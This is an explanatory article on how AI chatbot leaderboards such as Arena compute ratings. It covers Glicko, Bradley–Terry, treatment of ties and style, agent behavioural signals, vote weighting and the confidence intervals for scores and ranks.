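In Glicko, a new model with a rating of 1,000 and a deviation of 350 has a step size of 350 against an opponent with the same rating. One win raises its rating to 1,175 and reduces its deviation to 247. If it then loses to another opponent rated 1,000, its rating drops to 991. An established model with a deviation of 50 has a step size of 14, so a win against an equally rated opponent would add 7 points. If the opponent's rating is also uncertain, Glicko gives the result less weight.

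The initial deviation sets the strength of the prior. A low value keeps a new model near its starting rating for longer, and a high value lets the first few votes move the rating by hundreds of points. TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for video games, also stores an uncertainty for each player and can rate teams. In both systems, the uncertainty grows again while a player is inactive. This makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but less so for a language model with fixed weights.

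Daynauth and colleagues compared Glicko with Elo, Bradley–Terry and a Markov chain, which ranks models by how often a random walk visits them when it moves mostly from losers to winners. They used 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. A second dataset, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

In one test, the researchers took every set of three models in which the first beat the second in most votes and the second beat the third, and counted how often each system ranked the three in that order. In the other test, they fitted the systems to 75% of the votes and predicted how many of the remaining votes each model would win. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of overlap between predicted and actual wins, where 1 is perfect.

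| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets such as Arena's and Bradley–Terry for small, balanced ones. Elo had the top F1 score on Arena, but they advise against it because its results varied most with *K* and some of its ranks on SLAM were still unstable after 1,000 reshufflings.

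The case for Glicko on Arena's data rests on the F1 scores, since Bradley–Terry kept far more sets of three in order. A poor fit between the Bradley–Terry equation and the real win rates is a likelier cause of its lower F1 than the "rare events" problem Daynauth and colleagues blame, in which logistic regression exaggerates when one outcome is scarce. Their main example, GPT-4-Turbo, had 3,979 losses and 12,288 wins, so its losses weren't scarce.

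The comparison is also weak evidence about new models, because even the model with the fewest Arena votes would have had about 700 in the training portion. Changing Glicko's initial deviation made little difference, and Daynauth and colleagues suggest this was because each model had played so many games.

### From first vote to listing on Arena

Arena deals with the cold start mainly by waiting to list a new public model on the leaderboard until it has collected enough votes for its rating to stabilise. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes, and most models collect more. For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) calculates a 95% margin of error of about 681/√*n* points after *n* votes. At 1,000 votes this is 22 points either way, which is still wide compared with the gaps at the top of the leaderboard.

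Arena normally gives public models equal chances of appearing, but shows new and leading ones more often. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow each pair's confidence interval. If the results of two pairs vary equally, this rule selects a pair with 10 votes about 30 times as often as one with 100. In their simulation, the rule reduced the votes needed to reach a set precision from 6,800 to 4,400 for win rates, but only from 17,200 to 16,400 for the models' scores.

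Developers can also collect votes on an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked such a model's score as "preliminary" after release until it receives enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. The tag is a warning that early voters and their prompts may differ from later ones, which is a separate problem from having too few votes.

Arena sometimes changes which votes count after listing a model. It added Claude Fable 5 to several leaderboards in June 2026, and on 12 July it recalculated the model's scores on four of them using only votes from 1 July onwards. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons between two models. This helps new models collect votes faster, but these chats contain longer and harder prompts, so a new model's votes come from a different mix of prompts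 than many of the votes for older models.

### Giving rare votes more weight

Showing some models more often affects every model's score, because the most frequent pairings dominate the fit. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved scheme that weights each vote inversely to how often its type of battle appears, to treat models with few votes fairly.

Suppose voters have compared a new model with two others, X and Y, both with well-established ratings of 1,000. The new model won 45 of 90 votes in the comparison with X and 8 of 10 in the comparison with Y. To give the two comparisons equal total weight, each vote in the second must count nine times as much as each vote in the first.

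| | Every vote equal | Weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Combined win rate | 53% | 65% |
| Score | 1,021 | 1,108 |
| Change if one win against X becomes a loss | −7 | −4 |
| Change if one win against Y becomes a loss | −7 | −37 |
| Approximate 95% margin | ±67 | ±103 |

The weights make the score depend more on ten votes without adding any information about Y, so chance has a larger effect and the interval widens. After the change, Arena reported wider intervals and more ties in rank, especially where models had few votes, as on its image understanding leaderboard. The scores themselves may change much less than in this example. Daynauth and colleagues tried a weighted regression on Arena's data and found that it had a negligible effect on their results.

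### What reweighting leaves uncorrected

Arena states that, thanks to reweighting, its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. In large samples, this is true of one kind of bias, which comes from how often the new model faces each opponent. Suppose the model's true win rates are 50% against X and 80% against Y. If it faces X nine times for every time it faces Y, its unweighted score tends towards 1,021. If it faces them equally often, that score tends towards 1,108. The weighted score tends towards 1,108 in both cases.

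That correction matters only because the example does not fit the Bradley–Terry equation, which predicts the same win rate against two opponents with equal ratings. If the equation held exactly, changing the schedule would not bias the score, and reweighting would only add noise. Weighting every pairing equally is also a choice, and it makes results against a weak old model count as much as results against the current leader.

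Reweighting cannot remove the bias that comes from having few votes. Suppose a model truly wins 75% of the time against an opponent at 1,000, so its correct score is 1,191. After 20 votes, 15 wins would give that score. One more win would raise it by 50 points, while one fewer would lower it by only 44, because a given change in win rate moves the score more when the win rate is further from 50%. Over many repetitions, the maximum likelihood score averages 1,204, even excluding the 0.3% of cases in which the model wins every vote and its score is infinite. Scores for weak models are too low on average. Reweighting can make this bias worse by concentrating the weight on a few votes, while a prior pulls the score towards the prior's centre and may overcorrect.

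At Arena's 1,000-vote minimum, the same calculation gives a bias of about a quarter of a point. The bias is larger for category scores, which are based on fewer votes. Arena classes 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, so a model with 1,000 votes would have about 55 in that category. Its score there would be about 4 points too high on average, though the margin of random error would be more than 90 points.

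Another bias persists even with unlimited votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines closely related models, such as two versions from one developer. In votes from 2024, the better of two versions won by more than their scores predicted. The fitted correction multiplies the score gap between versions by 1.37. Using the fitted model, the researchers simulated how well a developer could estimate a new version's win rate against its predecessor:

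| Votes for the new version | Typical error, votes against unrelated models | Typical error, votes against the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 percentage points | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With unrelated opponents, about 2.5 points of the error are bias from the plain Bradley–Terry equation, and more votes don't reduce it. The simulation assumes that the correction is right, so it measures how much error the misfit causes but isn't new evidence that the misfit exists. A developer deciding whether to replace an old version would do better to compare it directly with the new one than to subtract their leaderboard scores.

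### Smaller arenas

Sites with less traffic can't wait for 1,000 votes. CoArena, where people compare AI agents that operate a computer, withholds a new agent's fitted score until the agent has 30 rated battles. By Kovuru and Jannu's formula, the margin of error at 30 battles is at least 124 points either way. To collect votes on new agents faster, the site picks an agent with no battles five times as often as one with 96. It also leaves provisional agents out of the average that sets the scale, so that their erratic early scores can't shift the other agents' scores.

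Until an agent reaches 30 battles, CoArena displays an Elo-style rating with an interval covering the full scale. The rating's step size starts at 48 and falls towards 12 as battles accumulate. Kovuru and Jannu say they never give a newcomer a rating that implies it is average, but the temporary rating needs a starting value, which is 1,000 in their simulation. The fitted score also includes a very weak penalty. An agent that won all 30 of its battles against opponents rated 1,000 would enter the leaderboard at about 2,425.

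BigCodeArena's code sets no minimum number of votes per model. It gives every model 1,000 points when there are fewer than two comparisons, or when all the results so far are of one kind, for instance if the model shown on the left has won every time. A model with five straight wins can therefore have the same score as the models it beat. The code calculates no confidence interval when there are fewer than ten comparisons in total.

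These rules apply to the dataset as a whole, so they stop protecting new models once the site has a reasonable number of votes. If a model then joins and wins its only comparison, the fit has no penalty, so the model's score depends on when the software stops searching. The code estimates uncertainty by drawing random samples from the existing votes, but the new model is unbeaten in every sample that includes it. Its uncertainty interval therefore can't reflect the possibility that it is an average model that won one vote by chance.

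## How ties, style and missing events are counted

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three public datasets of Arena votes, in which roughly 30% to 40% of votes were draws. The Bradley–Terry equation gives only the chance that one model beats the other, so the analyst has to decide how to count a draw. Collecting more votes doesn't remove that decision, because the new votes will include draws too.

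### Half a win and half a loss

The usual rule counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains how Arena does this with whole-number weights. A decisive vote enters the regression with a weight of 2, and a tie enters as one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the maximum likelihood scores, but it halves the influence of a fixed penalty added to the summed loss. The FastChat code treats Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons alike, so a tie between two excellent answers affects the scores in the same way as a tie between two bad ones.

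For a model with *w* wins, *l* losses and *t* ties against one opponent at zero, the rule gives

$$\text{score} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{w+t/2}{l+t/2}$$

Ties therefore act like pseudo-votes, with k = t/2, except that their pull towards the opponent never fades if the tie rate stays constant.

Chiang and colleagues also suggested dropping ties, which makes the rating gap 400 log₁₀(*w*/*l*). Whether ties are dropped or counted as halves can reverse a ranking. Suppose models C and D have each had 100 votes against the same opponent. C has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, and D has 30 wins, 15 losses and 55 ties. Counting ties as halves puts C 70 points above the opponent and D 53 points above. Dropping them puts D 120 points above and C 89.

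### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians worked out a third option decades ago, which *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reviews. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 adds a threshold that a competitor has to clear before a judge declares it the winner:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \theta\gamma_j}, \qquad \theta \ge 1$$

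The tie takes whatever probability the two possible wins leave over. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and at θ = 2 two equal models tie a third of the time. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

Here ν sets how common ties are, and when ν = 1, equally strong models again tie in a third of their votes. Both methods add one parameter, which the analyst estimates from all the votes together. In both, ties are most likely between equally strong models and become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

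Fitting all four rules to the records of C and D gives these scores:

| Treatment of ties | C (50–30–20) | D (30–15–55) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win, half a loss | 70 | 53 | C |
| Dropped | 89 | 120 | D |
| Rao–Kupper | 95 | 55 | C |
| Davidson | 115 | 85 | C |

The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the same gap implies different win rates under each rule. D falls behind under both tie models because its 55 ties count as evidence that it is close to its opponent. Davidson's fit uses only each model's wins plus half its ties, which come to 60 for C and 57.5 for D. It must therefore rank models in the same order as the half-and-half rule when they all face the same schedule. Switching to Davidson's model improves the predicted rate of ties but does not give a neutral comparison of C and D, because the model assumes that a tie means near-equality.

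*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each side in its Bradley–Terry ranking and fits Davidson's model as an alternative.

### What a draw means

*Interpretable Feature Discovery* points out that the classical models come from settings where ties were a minority of results and happened between near-equal players. Tang and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models, using 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 search models and 30,000 on 17 models that handle images. They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They then repeated the process, still predicting ties but not updating the ratings after them.

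Ignoring draws improved predictions under all four rating systems tested. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The gain was small, though. On the search data, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The test also used ratings that change after every vote, so it doesn't show how much a batch fit like Arena's would gain.

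To find out what draws have in common, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the prompts of 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were 4% to 11% less common among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

The result on rating gaps is weaker evidence against the tie models than it looks, because Davidson's model with ν = 1 also predicts a nearly flat curve: ties in 33% of votes between equally rated models, 32% at a gap of 100 points and 30% at 200 points. The result on prompts is stronger evidence against them, because neither tie model has a term for the prompt. If a new model's first visitors ask easy questions, the resulting ties will pull its score towards those of its opponents, even if it is much better.

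*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) also reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. That experiment compared five models using chrF, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference, and varied the tie probability from 0 to 1, so it provides little evidence about why people choose a tie.

Dropping draws also hides useful information. D beat its opponent two to one when voters had a preference, but in 70 votes out of 100 they either saw no difference or preferred the opponent. A company deciding whether to pay extra for D would want to know that. The two rules measure different things, and a leaderboard could print the tie rate beside the score.

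Arena's leaderboards now seem to mix the two. When Arena converts an ordinary chat into a comparison, it discards the vote if the user presses "skip", so every vote it keeps from these chats is decisive. If everyone who would have called a tie skipped instead, C would score 89 on converted chats and 70 on ordinary battles, even though people thought the same of it in both.

### Taking length and formatting out of the score

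Even a decisive vote leaves open what the voter was responding to. A model may win because its answer is right, or because it is long and neatly laid out. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds features of the two answers to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(u_A - u_B + \sum_s \beta_s z_s\Bigr)$$

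Each *z* measures how the answers differ in one feature, and its coefficient β measures how much voters respond to that difference. The four features in the first version were length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in each feature by the sum for both answers, then normalise the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

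Suppose that when two models are equally good, the one whose answer is twice as long wins 55% of the time. A model that always writes twice as much as its opponents then gets about 35 points of its ordinary score from length. Style control would remove those points, enough to drop the leader of Arena's text leaderboard to about fifteenth place.

The adjusted score predicts how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. A model that always writes long answers may have almost no votes from such comparisons, so the regression relies on β, which it estimates from all the models' votes and applies to every model alike. The correction for a new model with a few dozen votes therefore reflects almost entirely how voters reacted to other models' long answers. The correction is the same even if the new model's answers are long because they contain more useful material.

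In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

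Arena later made style control the default on some leaderboards. In August 2025 it made "ordinary Bradley-Terry" the default for search-based models, because it had noticed that style affects votes differently there and wanted to study the effect first. That wording implies that other leaderboards already used style control by default. The text leaderboard apparently still did in 2026. andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the published style-controlled data, and an Arena employee added it by hand. Arena's *FAQ* also gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra terms.

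### Is style a bias?

Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The case for removing the effect of style is strongest where the style is easy to produce. A developer can train a model to write longer answers with more headings, and if voters reward this, the model's rating rises without the model becoming more accurate or capable. The higher rating is no use to someone who plans to tell the model to be brief or to pass its output to another program.

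Headings can make an answer easier to follow, and an extra paragraph may contain the explanation that the reader needed, so a vote for such an answer is a real preference. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, subtracting the whole effect of length would penalise the model for reasoning well. Their regression can't separate the effect of length from that of better reasoning because it uses only observed votes, so they proposed randomised trials.

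The list of features to control for is also open-ended. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emotional tone after newer models began to sound more expressive. Evaluators could also control for politeness, humour or willingness to answer, but each addition would move the score further from what voters chose. The ordinary score better reflects which answers people like as written. The style-controlled score is more useful to a buyer who cares about content and can set the style separately, but it rests on a stronger assumption, and calling it the voters' preference would be misleading.

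### Screen position and the earlier conversation

Position is an easier case than style, because nobody values an answer for appearing on the left of the screen. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it found that voters in those chats favoured Model A, the one on the left. It also found an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. It corrected for both as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The search leaderboard has therefore had at least two extra terms since then, whether or not it corrects for style by default.

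Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either bias, but a hypothetical case shows why position bias matters less. If the left-hand model won 52% of votes between two equally strong models, being on the left would give it a 14-point advantage. But with sides assigned at random, each model would appear on the left about half the time, and over 1,000 votes the remaining imbalance would usually move its score by less than a point.

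The same-developer advantage doesn't average out in this way. People choose which model to talk to in an ordinary chat, so the earlier conversation comes most often from the developers with the most popular models. If sharing a developer turns an even contest into 55% to 45%, and this applies to a fifth of one model's votes and none of a rival's, the first model would gain about 7 points, which was the gap between the top two models on the text leaderboard. A new company's first model would not get this advantage, because it would have no popular predecessor.

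Some of that advantage may reflect real preferences. A person who chose to talk to Claude may like the way Claude models write, or may value an answer that fits what came before. The correction removes the effect of these preferences along with any unfair benefit. This makes sense for a general ranking, but less so for choosing a model to take over a conversation halfway through.

### Mistakes that never happened

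Arena's leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, relies on behavioural signals instead of pairwise votes. A user works with one randomly assigned agent, and Arena derives signals from the session, such as whether the user approved the result or complained about it. It uses these signals to estimate how much better or worse each agent does than the average one, without a Bradley–Terry fit. As with preference votes, it is difficult to decide how to treat missing data.

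Two of the original signals, from June 2026, depended on something going wrong. "Steerability" measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, and "bash recovery" measured how many further attempts an agent needed after an error of its own on the command line. An agent that made no mistakes had nothing to fix and so earned no credit. The table shows the effect on steerability with three invented agents, using a simplified version of the new rule:

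| | Agent M | Agent N | Agent O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Turns the user had to correct | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Corrections that worked | 16 | 3 | none to count |
| Score from corrections only | 80% | 75% | undefined |
| Share of turns needing no correction | 80% | 96% | 100% |

When only corrections count, the most careless agent scores higher than N, and O has no score. N's score is also unstable, since one more successful fix would have raised it to 100%. The old rule thus left the best agents with the least data, and Arena noted that the newest leading models do need correcting less often than others.

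On 30 September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn that it can judge, so getting something right the first time counts in an agent's favour. Repeated corrections still weigh more heavily than a single one that the agent deals with immediately. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability", the number of failures per command, under which a session with no failures also helps. Many models' scores shifted, but Arena replaced its simple rules for detecting failures with a language model that judges each command at the same time, so it is unclear from the shifts how much the missing credit had mattered. In November, one answer on Arena's help page (2026) still described bash reliability as the number of retries after a failure.

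Steerability and bash reliability have a large influence on the published ranking because they are two of the four signals averaged with equal weight to produce the headline score. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed both signals on 22 November for 69 models, with data from 1,064,228 sessions.

The new rules also have defaults. If a user says nothing about an error because she hasn't noticed it, the turn may count as a success. Counting failures per command favours an agent that splits its work into many trivial commands, since two failures in 100 commands is a lower failure rate than one in ten. A session without any commands still provides no evidence about bash reliability, and 59% of sessions had none in one week that Arena analysed around the leaderboard's launch.

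## How uncertain a score and a rank are

Leaderboards usually show a margin beside each score, such as 1,500 ± 8. The range from 1,492 to 1,508 is a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected the same number of votes many times and recomputed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. Statisticians call that percentage the interval's coverage. The true score here is the one that unlimited similar votes would give, so the margin doesn't account for errors from unrepresentative voters or a poor rule for ties.

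### Two ways to compute an interval

Arena first used the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the votes already collected. In Clayton's description, the program draws *N* votes at random from the *N* collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others never. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the redrawn votes and repeats this 100 times. The median of a model's 100 scores becomes its published score, and their spread gives the interval. With 100 rounds, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme scores on that side, so the ends shift a little from run to run.

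The program has to draw every vote separately. To save time, Clayton first tried drawing from the list of distinct results, but the output was very different because leaving out one entry removed every vote with the same two models and the same outcome. He solved this by randomly drawing the number of times each distinct result should appear.

On 23 July 2025, Arena announced that it had replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives the intervals in one calculation. The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell-shaped normal curve. With one model's score fixed at zero, the uncertainty of all the other scores is

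$$\text{Var}(\hat u) \approx H^{-1} J H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_v p_v(1-p_v)\,x_v x_v^{\top}, \qquad J = \sum_v (y_v-p_v)^2\,x_v x_v^{\top}$$

Here *x* is the vote's row in the regression (+1 for one model, −1 for the other), *y* is the result and *p* is the win probability the fitted model predicts. *H* measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best-fitting scores, and *J* measures how far the results scatter around the predictions. Statisticians call the formula a sandwich because *J* sits between two copies of the inverse of *H*. If the analyst weights the votes, each vote's term is multiplied by its weight in *H* and by the square of its weight in *J*, so a few heavily weighted votes widen the interval.

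When the Bradley–Terry equation is correct and there are no ties, *H* and *J* are equal on average and the formula reduces to the inverse of *H*. Ties make *J* smaller than *H*. For example, a tie between two equally strong models matches the predicted average of one half, so it adds to *H* but not to *J*. If 35% of votes are ties, the sandwich interval is 19% narrower than the one based on the inverse of *H*.

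The two methods give nearly the same intervals on large samples. When Chiang and colleagues ran both on 213,576 Arena votes, the intervals often looked identical. They chose the sandwich in their 2024 paper because its intervals were slightly smaller in large samples, although Arena's changelog dates the leaderboard's switch to 2025. When they simulated votes from known scores, the intervals had close to the intended coverage regardless of the number of models. They ran only 20 trials per setting, however, and generated the votes from the Bradley–Terry equation itself.

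Both methods assume that the votes are independent draws from one population. The sandwich formula also needs enough votes for the error in a score to follow a normal distribution, and its intervals are always symmetric. The bootstrap can produce asymmetric intervals, but it can only resample the observed votes.

Neither method needs the Bradley–Terry equation to be true. If it is false, the interval describes the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which may not be what a reader wants to know. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores can rank models misleadingly when preferences run in cycles. The paper instead defines a score directly from the win rates, for example as a model's average chance of beating each of the others, and derives intervals for it. Its method assumes that every pair of models has some chance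 of being compared, so it would not cover a pair in which Arena withdrew one model before adding the other.

### How many votes a gap needs

For a model facing one opponent whose score is known exactly, the formula is short enough to work out by hand. The variance of the score in natural-logarithm units is 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)) after *n* votes with a win rate of *p*. Taking the square root and multiplying by 400/ln 10 gives the standard error, or typical error, in points:

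$$\text{SE} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{when } p = \tfrac12$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives Kovuru and Jannu's margin of 681/√*n* points, or about 22 points after 1,000 votes.

The same formula gives the number of direct votes needed to tell two models apart. The interval excludes zero once the measured gap is larger than 681/√*n*. For a gap of *d* points this takes (681/*d*)² votes, or about 4,600 for a gap of 10 points. With that many votes, chance will still make the measured gap smaller than the true one half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires about twice as many votes.

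| True gap | Win rate | Votes for a typical interval to exclude zero | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.1% | 464,000 | 947,000 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 34 points | 54.9% | 400 | 820 |

In November 2026, the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard were seven points apart, and the average pair of models had 102 direct votes. Most of the evidence on such a gap is therefore indirect, and indirect evidence is weaker. If two models have been compared only with other, well-established models, the errors in both scores contribute to the error in the gap. Its standard error is 347√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of votes for each model. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 9,300 votes per model, or 18,600 in total, four times as many as a direct comparison needs.

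The rule of thumb assumes near-even contests. For a model that wins 90% of its votes, the constant rises from 347 to 579. The rule also treats the opponents' scores as exact and all votes as independent and equally weighted, and it ignores ties. Ties narrow the margin of error but also pull the scores together. If a model leads by 10 points among decisive votes and 35% of all votes are ties, counting each tie as half a win for each model shrinks its lead to 6.5 points. Detecting that lead takes about 7,100 votes, of which 4,600 are decisive. Leaving ties out would require about as many decisive votes, so the ties don't help detect the lead.

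With a very large sample, an interval can exclude zero even when the gap is too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) suggests testing whether the gap exceeds a minimum that the analyst sets in advance. For instance, a company might decide that switching models is worth the cost only if the new model wins at least 52% of votes.

### One-sided records and small samples

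Formulas based on the central limit theorem work badly when a model has few votes, and they fail when it has won them all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this case for pass/fail tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, but the same arithmetic applies to wins and losses against one opponent. The standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* votes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero for a model that has won every vote. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every sample drawn from a record of wins contains only wins.

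Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that starts from the same uniform prior as Newman's, equivalent to one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the win rate follows a Beta(1 + *w*, 1 + *l*) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the win rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. They also endorse the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and uses no prior. The table applies all four methods to the records of models A and B.

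| 95% interval for the win rate | A (3 of 3) | B (70 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 100% to 100% | 61% to 79% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 61% to 79% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 60% to 78% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 40% to 99% | 60% to 78% |

The methods nearly agree about B, but only the last two give a sensible answer for A. The Bayesian interval for A runs from 72 points below its opponent to 879 above, which contains all of B's interval. The sandwich formula gives A no interval on the rating scale, because A's maximum likelihood score is infinite and both *H* and *J* are zero there.

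Bowyer and colleagues tested how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate by simulating 80,000 datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations. At 100 observations, intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 redrawn samples for each dataset. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

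The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates that were mostly high or mostly low. The Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those from the central limit theorem.

Their 92.5% doesn't carry over directly to a leaderboard, because Arena computes its intervals for scores rather than win rates. For a model that truly wins 95% of its votes, a win-rate interval based on 100 votes covers the true value only 88% of the time. A score interval covers it 97% of the time, but can't be computed in the 0.6% of cases where the model wins every vote. For a model with a true win rate near 50%, both intervals have 94% coverage. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes should therefore protect its overall scores from this problem, but small categories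 and smaller arenas are still at risk.

### When a prior moves the interval

A strong prior can shift the interval so far that it misses the true score. Suppose a model wins 90% of its votes against an opponent at the centre of the prior, so its true score is 382. Its most likely record after 20 votes is 18 wins and 2 losses. With no prior, the interval runs from 128 to 635. Adding five pseudo-wins and five pseudo-losses lowers the estimated score to 207. If the program counts these pseudo-votes as data when it computes the margin, the interval runs from 60 to 354, which is narrower and excludes the true score.

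Over many repetitions, this "95%" interval contains the true score only 39% of the time. With one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss, the figure is 96%. If the stronger prior is right, very strong models are rare and its intervals have the right coverage on average over all models, but they are still unreliable for an exceptional model. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors because an informative prior gives the best intervals only when it matches how the true values vary.

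### Several votes from one person

A person who dislikes long answers may vote against the same wordy model many times. Her tenth vote then adds less information than a first vote from someone new, but the standard formulas count them equally. If everyone casts *m* votes and any two votes by one person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If 1,000 votes come from 100 people who cast ten each, a correlation of 0.1 makes the factor 1.9. The margin rises from 22 points to 30, as if there had been only 526 independent votes. The effect is much larger when a few people supply most of the data. In Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 2,400 conversations per person, a correlation of just 0.01 would make 338,704 comparisons equivalent to about 13,700 independent ones.

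Analysts can estimate this effect from the data if they know who cast each vote. The clustered standard error that Bowyer and colleagues discuss takes every pair of observations in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average, and adds the sum of the products to the ordinary variance:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\sum_{i\neq j}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)$$

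When people vote consistently, the products are mostly positive, which widens the interval. An analyst using a bootstrap can draw people instead of votes and include all the votes of each person drawn. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the clustered formula also had too little coverage when the data were sparse. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate kept coverage close to the target.

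Neuhof and Benjamini show how much the apparent certainty of a ranking depends on what counts as one observation. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Fifteen models answered 100 questions in each subject, each phrased in 100 ways. When the researchers treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as independent, the ranking looked almost certain. When they treated each subject as one observation, the average gaps between models stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The wider intervals are the right ones for predicting performance on new subjects.

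The example that LMArena published with its Arena-Rank software loads only the two models' names and the winner of each vote, so its intervals can't account for repeat voters. Arena instead reduces dependence between votes by filtering them. It limits how many votes the most repeated prompts can contribute. This filter, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, removes about 10% of all votes. In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In its video arenas, several people could at first vote on the same pair of clips, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. These measures remove the most obvious repetition, but they still let an ordinary frequent visitor with consistent tastes contribute many related votes.

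### From a score to a range of ranks

A reader who wants to know whether a model is really in third place needs an interval for its rank. Arena now lists each model's "raw rank", its position by score, together with a rank spread computed from all the models' confidence intervals:

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end}\}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end}\}$$

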